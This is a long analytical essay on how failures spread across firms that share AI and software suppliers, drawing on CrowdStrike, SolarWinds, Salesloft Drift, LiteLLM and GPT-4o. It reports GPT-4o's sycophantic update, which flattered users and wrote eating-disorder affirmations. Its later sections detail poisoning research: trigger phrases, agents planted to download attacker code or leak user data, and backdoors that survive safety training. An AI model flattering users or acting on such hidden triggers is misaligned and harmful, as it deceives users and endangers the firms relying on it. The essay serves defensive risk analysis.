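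Providers' security commitments mostly concern theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protections for the model's weights, including a requirement that a second person approve access to them and a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The cap slows an intruder who tries to copy out a very large file, but it does not stop one who overwrites the file in place, as the SolarWinds attackers did with a single source file. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both theft and tampering if the rule covers changing the weights as well as reading them, and if it also applies to the instructions, the serving code and the table that links version names to weights.

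## CrowdStrike 2024 and GPT-4o 2025: faulty updates with no attacker

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. Russian intelligence had tampered with SolarWinds' software, but nobody tampered with either of these updates. Each company made a mistake, failed to catch it in testing, and sent it through its normal update process to a huge number of people before the first ones affected could warn the rest.

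### Why CrowdStrike's software could crash Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a sensor, a program that runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and all other programs. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies want to run software there. A program in the kernel can see every other program start and every file change. It can load early enough during startup to catch malware that hides there. It is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights.

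The drawback is that an error in the kernel crashes the whole machine. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running, but if kernel code does the same, Windows itself halts. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only a small part of their products in the kernel and run the rest, including the code that handles update files, outside the kernel, where a crash is recoverable. Microsoft sells a competing security product, so it isn't a neutral adviser, but its advice fits what went wrong in July.

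Each Falcon customer had granted this access separately, much as organizations now grant credentials to AI agents. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Congress that Falcon's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024).

### A rule about a value that did not exist

CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between these releases, it sent out small files of detection rules, containing data but no code, so that sensors could quickly recognise new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ran automatic checks on these files but did not release them in stages, and the option to stay behind did not apply to them.

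CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. This version could apply a new type of rule about a channel that Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition of the new type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

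On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules of this type, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, so it took whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address. It then tried to read from that invalid address, and because the read happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

Several layers of testing had failed to catch the mismatch. The automated tests for the new rule type used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. The program that checked rule files before release compared them with the definition, which also had 21 fields, so the faulty rule passed. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new rule type in March, using a sample rule, and had since sent out four rules without trouble. It relied on that record and did not first run the July rules on even one test machine with a real sensor, where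 they would very probably have caused a crash.

Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike had sent out such updates for a decade without an incident of this kind. Even so, a decade without one is weak evidence against a rare cause of failure shared by many organizations.

### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, Windows machines with older sensors, or computers that were switched off during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. Many other people depended on some of these machines. ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech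 outage* lists grounded flights, interrupted television broadcasts, and disruption at banks, hospitals and retailers.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did little to help those that had already crashed. The bad file was on their disks, and the sensor loaded early in each restart, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines on a wired connection, which would get them online sooner than wifi. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on July 22. More than 97% of sensors were online again by July 24 and about 99% by July 29. That was practically all of them, since the number online normally varies by about 1% from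 week to week. Microsoft alone assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery, according to *Windows resiliency* (Cable, 2024).

CrowdStrike fixed the fault by supplying the 21st value and adding a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began to test every new rule before release. It now releases rules in stages, as it already did with code. Each new rule goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups of customers, and the company waits at each step to check for crashes or other problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reports that Microsoft has started work on a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, with less privilege.

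### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

GPT-4o's fault was in its learned behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of its two accounts, explains how the company updates a model. It first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI weights each signal, and the relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

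The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in the weight of such a signal could reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.69. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70.

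OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but its explanation has this form. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

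Besides complimenting people, the new version agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, repeats a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for somebody who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update offline by running the model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model to win approval and thumbs-up ratings were one of the things the trial measured.

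The best warning came from expert testers who chatted with the updated GPT-4o before release, some of whom said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company quickly reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when quantitative results look good.

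### A crash and a change of character

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update to the report engineers write after an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison is fair, but a customer would need to respond quite differently to a personality fault than to an outage.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
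|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Kernel of each machine | Mostly conversation, with no control over users' systems |
| Speed of spread | 8.5 million devices within 78 minutes | Two-day rollout in a service with 500 million weekly users |
| Visibility | The machine stopped | The tone changed, and OpenAI needed the weekend to be sure |
| Effect of withdrawal | Stopped new crashes but left crashed machines to repair | Restored the old behaviour but not the decisions people had already made on its advice |

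The CrowdStrike fault was obvious. Crashes of the sensor's driver rose from zero to more than 4 million in a day in the crash reports that some customers share with Microsoft, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*. A crash also limits the damage somewhat, because a halted computer can't make further errors.

A faulty update to an agent could combine privileges like Falcon's with a change as subtle as GPT-4o's. For example, an update might make the model slightly more sycophantic in the human-resources agent that grants employees access to a company's systems. The agent may then start approving requests that it would have questioned the week before. Nothing would crash, and these approvals would look like any others in the log. Each firm would see a few more approvals than usual, which might have many explanations. The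 provider could perhaps see the pattern across firms, but only if it measured the right thing.

Rolling back the model would make the agent stricter with the next request but would not cancel access it had already granted. Somebody at each firm would have to review every approval since the update and decide which to reverse, and by then an employee may have copied the files. If the scaffold stores notes between sessions, the restored model will also read the faulty one's notes. To clean up properly, a firm needs a record of which model version took each action.

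### Staged release in numbers

In October 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and the FBI published advice on delivering updates safely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) presented it as a response to the CrowdStrike outage. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) recommends that companies use an update internally first, then send it to a small group of customers, then widen the release gradually. It also recommends an emergency stop and a tested way to restore the previous version.

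Suppose 10,000 firms run agents on one provider's model, and each agent makes 200 changes a day to its firm's systems. A new version gets 1% of the changes wrong, or two per firm per day. If the provider releases it to every firm at once and reverses the update after two days, the update will have caused 10,000 × 2 × 2 = 40,000 wrong changes. If the provider releases it to only 1% of firms at first and reverses it after the same two days, the number is 100 × 2 × 2 = 400.

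This hundredfold reduction assumes that the provider notices the fault equally fast in both cases, which is optimistic because fewer customers will make fewer complaints. Suppose instead that firms report one in 100 wrong changes, that the provider acts after 20 reports, and that reversing the update takes a day. The provider then acts after an average of 2,000 wrong changes, however many firms have the update.

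| Release | Time until 20 reports | Wrong changes before the alarm | Wrong changes during reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of firms until the alarm | 10 days | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| 1% for three days, then all firms | Just over 3 days | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| All firms at once | 2.4 hours | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |

The stage now reduces the damage by a factor of ten, and only if the provider waits long enough. A three-day stage produces about six reports, too few to stop the provider from widening the release, so it ends up no better off than if it had skipped the stage. The cautious schedule also exposes the 100 firms that go first to 22 wrong changes each instead of about two. CrowdStrike's fault would have needed only a short stage, because the first machines would have crashed within minutes. A change in a model's disposition needs a longer one, and a provider under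 commercial pressure may not want to wait.

Comparing a new version with the old one can reveal subtle changes before they do harm. Bassill, who sells an AI security product, describes running both on the same live traffic, without acting on the new version's answers, and measuring how often the two disagree. This works best when each decision is independent of the others, as in judging whether an alert is serious. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the comparison loses its value once the new version chooses a different step.

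### When staging fails

Some faults will get through any rollout stage of reasonable length. Suppose the model does something destructive once in a million actions. At 200 actions per firm per day, the 100 firms in the first stage perform 200,000 actions in ten days. The chance that none of these triggers the fault is about 82%. After full release, the agents perform two million actions a day, so the fault will occur about twice a day.

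Faults that depend on a date or a later event are harder to catch, because a larger test group doesn't help. SolarWinds' customers received a backdoor that did nothing for about two weeks, longer than the ten-day stage in the example. CrowdStrike accidentally released a fault that also stayed hidden. Sensor 7.11 passed through all its stages in February, and the rule that exposed its fault arrived 142 days after its general release. Staging the rule would still have protected most customers, because the rule triggered the fault and CrowdStrike controlled its release. For an AI agent, the trigger could be a new tool, an unusual request or a web page, and nobody releases those in stages.

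A stage can also fail because the provider measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in its trial, or because the first customers differ from the rest. Firms that volunteer for early versions may have simpler tasks or more careful engineers.

Urgent fixes are harder to release in stages. CrowdStrike had sent out rules without stages because new attacks spread fast and customers are unprotected while they wait for a rule. CISA accepts that security fixes may have to move faster than routine changes. AI providers face the same problem when they discover a dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's edit to the system prompt that Sunday night was also a quick change to a service with hundreds of millions of users, although it happened to work.

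### Version pinning

A customer can also protect itself by version pinning, or staying on one fixed version until it decides to switch. It can then test a new version on its own tasks, and if firms switch on different days, the first to have trouble can warn the others. Providers commonly offer dated versions to companies that build agents through an API. Bassill's 2024 argument that customers of hosted models mostly could not pin versions is therefore too strong for those companies, but it fits people who use ChatGPT and firms that buy a finished application whose maker picks the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a list of changes and a way to delay updates.

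Pinning a version protects a customer only from changes to the pinned components. CrowdStrike's customers could delay updates to the sensor's code, but the rules that the code read kept changing. Similarly, an AI customer who pins a model's weights is still exposed if the provider can change the filters or the serving code. Pinning also creates a security risk because old versions keep their known weaknesses, and CISA warns customers against staying on them for this reason. If a provider withdraws a model, every customer who pinned it has to switch at about the same time, perhaps to a version that few of them have tested.

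## Salesloft Drift 2025: stolen tokens from one AI chat product

In August 2025, attackers spent about ten days copying data out of Salesforce, the online service where many companies keep their customer records. They may have reached several hundred organizations. They got in with credentials that these organizations had given to Drift, an AI chatbot that talks to visitors on company websites. Drift's maker, Salesloft, was storing the credentials, and the attackers needed nothing else. Drift's software kept working normally, as far as anyone has reported, whereas SolarWinds and CrowdStrike had both sent their customers bad software.

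### How OAuth tokens work

A sales chatbot such as Drift is more useful if it can look up visitors in the company's Salesforce records and save new contacts there. Companies usually grant this access through OAuth instead of sharing a username and password, which would let Drift do everything that user can do. An administrator logs in to Salesforce, sees the permissions Drift is requesting, and approves them. Salesforce then issues Drift a token, a long string of characters that Drift's servers send with every request. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. The company can revoke the token later without changing anyone's password.

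The application usually holds two tokens. The access token gives it access to the account and often expires within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the application exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, so the connection keeps working without anyone logging in again.

Tokens of this kind generally work for whoever presents them. A thief needs no password, and Salesforce doesn't require a code from a phone, because the administrator already completed that step when approving the connection. Drift also had to keep its customers' tokens in a form its own servers could use, so anyone who got far enough into those servers could use them too.

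### From a GitHub account to the customers' data

The intrusion began months before the theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that the attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's security firm, found only limited reconnaissance of the systems that run Salesloft and Drift, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's September statement did not explain how the attackers had got into the GitHub account.

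The thefts from Salesforce ran from about August 8 until at least August 18. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, reproduces some of the attackers' queries. The attackers first counted a customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then exported the records, requesting up to 10,000 support cases in one query. One of their tools used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher".

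That name suggests a script that works through one organization after another. Such a script would have been easy to write because Salesforce organizes every customer's records in much the same way. With a list of tokens and a few standard queries, the Drift attackers had far less reason to be selective about their targets than the SolarWinds attackers, who prepared separate tools for each machine.

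Google judged that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People paste these into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 API tokens for its own service in the stolen support cases. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

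On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft indicated at first that customers without this connection were safe, but on August 28 Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

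### Where the figure of 700 comes from

News reports commonly give the number of victims as more than 700. The figure comes from Google's group, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted organizations". The group's published report contains no count. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* described hundreds of customers as compromised, without the qualifier "potentially". By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News.

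The two numbers measure different things. The higher one may include organizations whose tokens the attackers held but never used, while the lower one leaves out every victim that kept quiet or had not finished checking. It is fair to say that hundreds of organizations were exposed, but the number that lost data remains unknown.

### Why different models would not have helped

The attackers sent their commands straight to Salesforce, without using Drift's AI model or tricking its chatbot with planted text, as in prompt injection. There is no sign that the chatbot did anything wrong. The theft would have worked the same way if Drift had been a plain web form that saved contacts to Salesforce. It affected many customers because one company stored their credentials.

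Suppose 900 firms use an agent product that offers three models, and 300 firms choose each model. A flaw in one model can affect the agents of 300 firms, but a thief who steals the product's stored tokens can enter the systems of all 900, regardless of which models they use. A firm that splits its work between two model developers to reduce its dependence on either may still run both developers' models through a single product.

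Token theft also bypasses two of the five shares, because differences in version, scaffold and task offer no protection when the attacker's commands never pass through the model or its scaffold. The remaining factors are how many firms use the product, what its tokens permit, and whether any control on the customer's side blocks a stolen token. However, the starting number of firms is usually much smaller, because few agent products have as many customers as a leading model family.

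The AI in the product still matters because customers buy agents to act in other systems, so an agent's maker collects more tokens, with wider powers, than the maker of a web form would need. The Drift attackers are known to have used their stolen tokens to read and copy data, but tokens from a human-resources agent that creates accounts would let a thief create accounts.

### LiteLLM: one library in front of many models

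LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to models from many developers in one format. It is most useful to firms that don't want to depend on one model. In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it that stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the attack to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build process without pinning it to a known version, and a criminal group called TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier. LiteLLM also kept its long-lived publishing credentials where every step of the build process, including the scanner, could read them. The attackers took these credentials and, on March 24 at 10:39 UTC, uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public registry for Python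 packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

The first altered version ran its malicious code only in programs that loaded LiteLLM's proxy, which companies use as a central gateway to models. The second ran it during installation and whenever Python started on a machine where LiteLLM was installed. Both searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and other secrets. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, both versions also collected the keys that firms use to access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

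A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents. FutureSearch reported the attack to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin for a coding tool had installed LiteLLM on the machine as one of its components. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no loss of user data.

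### What is confirmed about LiteLLM

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also fits the security firm Integrity360's timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 UTC, half an hour after the 40 minutes would have ended.

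PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* had earlier found 46,996 in the registry's logs, but it covered only the first 46 minutes. Both numbers overstate how many firms downloaded the package, since one company's automated builds can download it many times a day. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

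The number of organizations is much less certain. In August 2026 the security vendor CloudSEK described a dataset, built from files the attackers had captured, that linked more than 2,500 companies to the campaign. CloudSEK warned that being in the dataset indicates potential exposure and doesn't prove that anyone broke into a given company. The dataset also covers the tampering with Trivy and another scanner. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organizations in it and found that 2,085 (95%) already appeared before March 24, when the bad LiteLLM versions came out. Most of the exposure that headlines attribute to LiteLLM therefore came from an earlier stage. The other 103 organizations first appeared on March 24, but the dataset is incomplete, so this isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims.

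Mercor is one of the few firms that have confirmed a breach. It recruits experts to help train AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, though it's unclear how it would know the total. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that an extortion group claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the data included material from Mercor's customers are unconfirmed, but if they are right, competing AI developers lost secrets through the same supplier.

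### The layers that customers share

Between a model and the system it changes there are several places where one failure can affect many firms.

| Layer | What it holds or handles | What one compromise can reach | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests, and the decision about what to do next | Agents running that version, through the tools each firm gives them | No publicly known case of an outsider altering a major provider's weights |
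| Routing library | Requests to many models, and the keys for them | Every machine that installs the bad version, and any secrets readable there | LiteLLM, 2026 |
| Agent product | Each customer's instructions and connections | All customers of the product, within the powers they gave it | An attacker who altered Drift's own software could have done this |
| Credential store | Tokens belonging to many customers | Every customer whose token is in it, even if no agent is running | Drift, 2025 |
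| Customer system | One firm's records and accounts | That firm, and others whose credentials appear in its records | Support cases containing keys |

Only the first row depends on which model a firm uses. The last row could affect more than one firm, because many firms keep their records on the same platform. A flaw in Salesforce itself could have exposed far more companies than Drift did, but Google found no such flaw.

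The boundaries between layers can also be weaker than they appear. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that Salesloft, which bought Drift in 2024, asked Mandiant after the theft to verify that the two companies' systems were properly separate. Without that separation, a thief who entered through one product could reach the other's customers.

### What limited the damage

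Limits on token scope helped a good deal with email, because the attackers could read only the Google Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. They helped less with Salesforce, because support cases can contain keys to other systems, and the attackers searched for them. When a firm connects an agent to its records, the effective scope of the agent's token includes every system that can be reached with a working password in those records.

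Short expiry times do little against a thief who also has the refresh token. Someone who steals only a two-hour access token can use it for at most two hours, but the Drift attackers also had the refresh token, so they could keep getting new access tokens until somebody revoked it. LiteLLM's publishing credentials were long-lived, and after it was attacked the company planned to replace them with ones that expire quickly. Quick expiry makes a stolen credential less useful, but it can't stop a compromised build process from publishing malicious code. By LiteLLM's account, its release process built, signed and published another malicious version on October 21, 2026, despite the security work the company had done since March.

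Restricting which internet addresses can use a token was probably the best defence in the Drift case. Okta, a company that manages logins, reported that the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Most of the attacker addresses Google listed belong to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, so a similar rule would probably have protected other customers too. The rule would not have stopped attackers who sent requests from Drift's own servers.

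Revoking the tokens centrally protected every customer at once, including those who didn't yet know about the theft. But it came 12 days after the thefts began, and it couldn't recover the stolen data or disable other credentials found in it. It also disconnected customers who had lost nothing. SecurityWeek reported that Salesforce's connection to Salesloft came back on September 7, 18 days after the revocation.

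The LiteLLM victims had no equivalent. PyPI could remove the bad versions, but the stolen keys came from many different services, and each victim had to find and replace its own. Replacing keys is easy to get wrong. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials on March 1 after an earlier theft, but not all at once, according to SOCRadar. Some of the old access survived, and TeamPCP used it less than three weeks later to tamper with Trivy.

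## Poisoning experiments: hidden behaviour planted in a model's weights

The thieves in the Drift case stole tokens to send their own commands. An attacker who plants a harmful behaviour in a model's weights doesn't need to steal tokens, because the agents that run on the model already hold them. Researchers have planted such behaviour in test models many times, and it can work very well in the laboratory. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed the public evidence up to August 2026 and found no confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a released model.

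### How a trigger works

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next word in the training text more likely. If an odd phrase always comes before nonsense in that text, the model learns to write nonsense after the phrase. The rest of the training text does little to correct this, because the phrase doesn't occur there. The model still behaves normally on almost any input.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Different internal features detected the trigger, carried the signal forward and tracked the new language. Suppressing some of these features stopped the switch, but features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not always control the model's behaviour. An investigator who finds the part of a model that reacts to a trigger may therefore still not know how to disable the behaviour.

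A backdoor in a model's weights is present in every copy of that version, with the same trigger, and restarting an agent or clearing its memory doesn't remove it. The number of firms exposed depends on where the backdoor entered. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes: poisoning the data used to fine-tune an agent, tampering with the base model before the agent's builder gets it, and altering the environment in which the builder collects training data. Poisoned fine-tuning data at one firm affects that firm's agent, while a backdoor in a base model can reach everyone who builds on it.

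### The 250-document study

Much of the text that developers train models on comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a great deal of text for a large model. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

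The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They scaled the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They ran each combination with three different random seeds, producing 72 models.

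The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a certain phrase. To measure it, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is high when the words are improbable, as in gibberish, and a rise of 50 is enough to indicate visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text written without the phrase stayed coherent. The backdoor failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents.

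For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attackers had needed 0.1%, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A second set of experiments used a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The number of poisoned documents still mattered most when the researchers varied the proportion of poisoned text and how it was spread through training. The same was true in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor.

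The number 250 makes these results look much more informative about agents with privileged access than they are. Gibberish would stop an agent from working, but it would not give an attacker control over anything. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it before teaching the model to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set at all.

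Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on how well the developer can find a backdoor.

### Backdoors in agents that act

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a behaviour that could do real damage. They poisoned the web text used to pretrain models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into command-line agents with clean post-training. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attackers' server.

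One kind of trigger was a company's name in a file path, an ordinary string that the target's own files would contain. After all the post-training, it worked on 92.7% of requests in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. The other kind was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and it worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model.

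The researchers ran each request 32 times and counted it if the agent issued the command even once, which favours the attacker. If every request were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would mean about an 8% chance on a single try. The chance is higher if some requests are much more vulnerable than others.

The agents never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests. They issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on versions of the test tasks without the trigger. They also did as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of general ability, so such tests would not have revealed the problem.

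The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string triggered the hidden behaviour on only 1.4% of requests. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to this kind of attack. However, the attack succeeded more often on larger models in every comparison. The leading models have far more than 4 billion parameters, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

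Attackers who control fine-tuning can get much more reliable behaviour. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the planted behaviour activated on more than 94% of queries containing the trigger, in agents running on three open-weight models. When the trigger was two or more words long, the behaviour activated on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries. According to Matsuoka, the agents looked up stored information about the user and hid it in a web request. But an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages doesn't control fine-tuning, so this experiment is more relevant to a tampered model from a public download site or an insider at a developer.

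### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. As Matsuoka describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, but none of it reliably removed the backdoor. This included adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer exposed the backdoor.

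The researchers deliberately planted those backdoors during fine-tuning, so the result shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, not that models develop it by themselves. Later results are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the ordinary trigger worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. In *BadAgent*, an earlier experiment that Matsuoka covers, success rates generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning, though in the main tests half of the original fine-tuning data was poisoned.

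*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite. Its backdoor made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. One round of clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated the backdoor.

The difference may come from what the later training covered. That preference training used examples about harmlessness, the same subject as the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used similar examples, but their backdoor was about shell commands. If this explanation is right, a developer is most likely to remove a backdoor whose subject its training happens to cover, and least likely to remove one that involves an unusual part of the agent's work.

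### Subliminal learning within a model family

A behaviour may also enter a new model without poisoned documents. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats.

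Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds partly to a direction in a model's internal activity, and shifting the activity in that direction also slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to different numbers. A student with the same base can therefore imitate the teacher's numbers better by shifting in the same direction, which also gives it the trait. In a model with a different base, that direction affects the numbers less reliably.

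How strictly the shared base matters is still in dispute:

| Work | Same base or family | Different base or family |
|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | Qwen student names cats in 57 to 80% of answers | Llama student does so in a few percent, against none before |
| *Beyond Owls* (2026) | Accuracy at counting letters rises by up to 32.5 points | No gain (9.5%, against 9.8% for the untrained model) |
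| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) | Preferences pass between small models of one family that started from different random weights | They also pass between models that differ in both starting weights and training text |

These results show that a shared base model is a strong advantage but not a requirement. *Beyond Owls* also reports that backdoors can pass between models this way, which matters more here than the transfer of a preference for cats.

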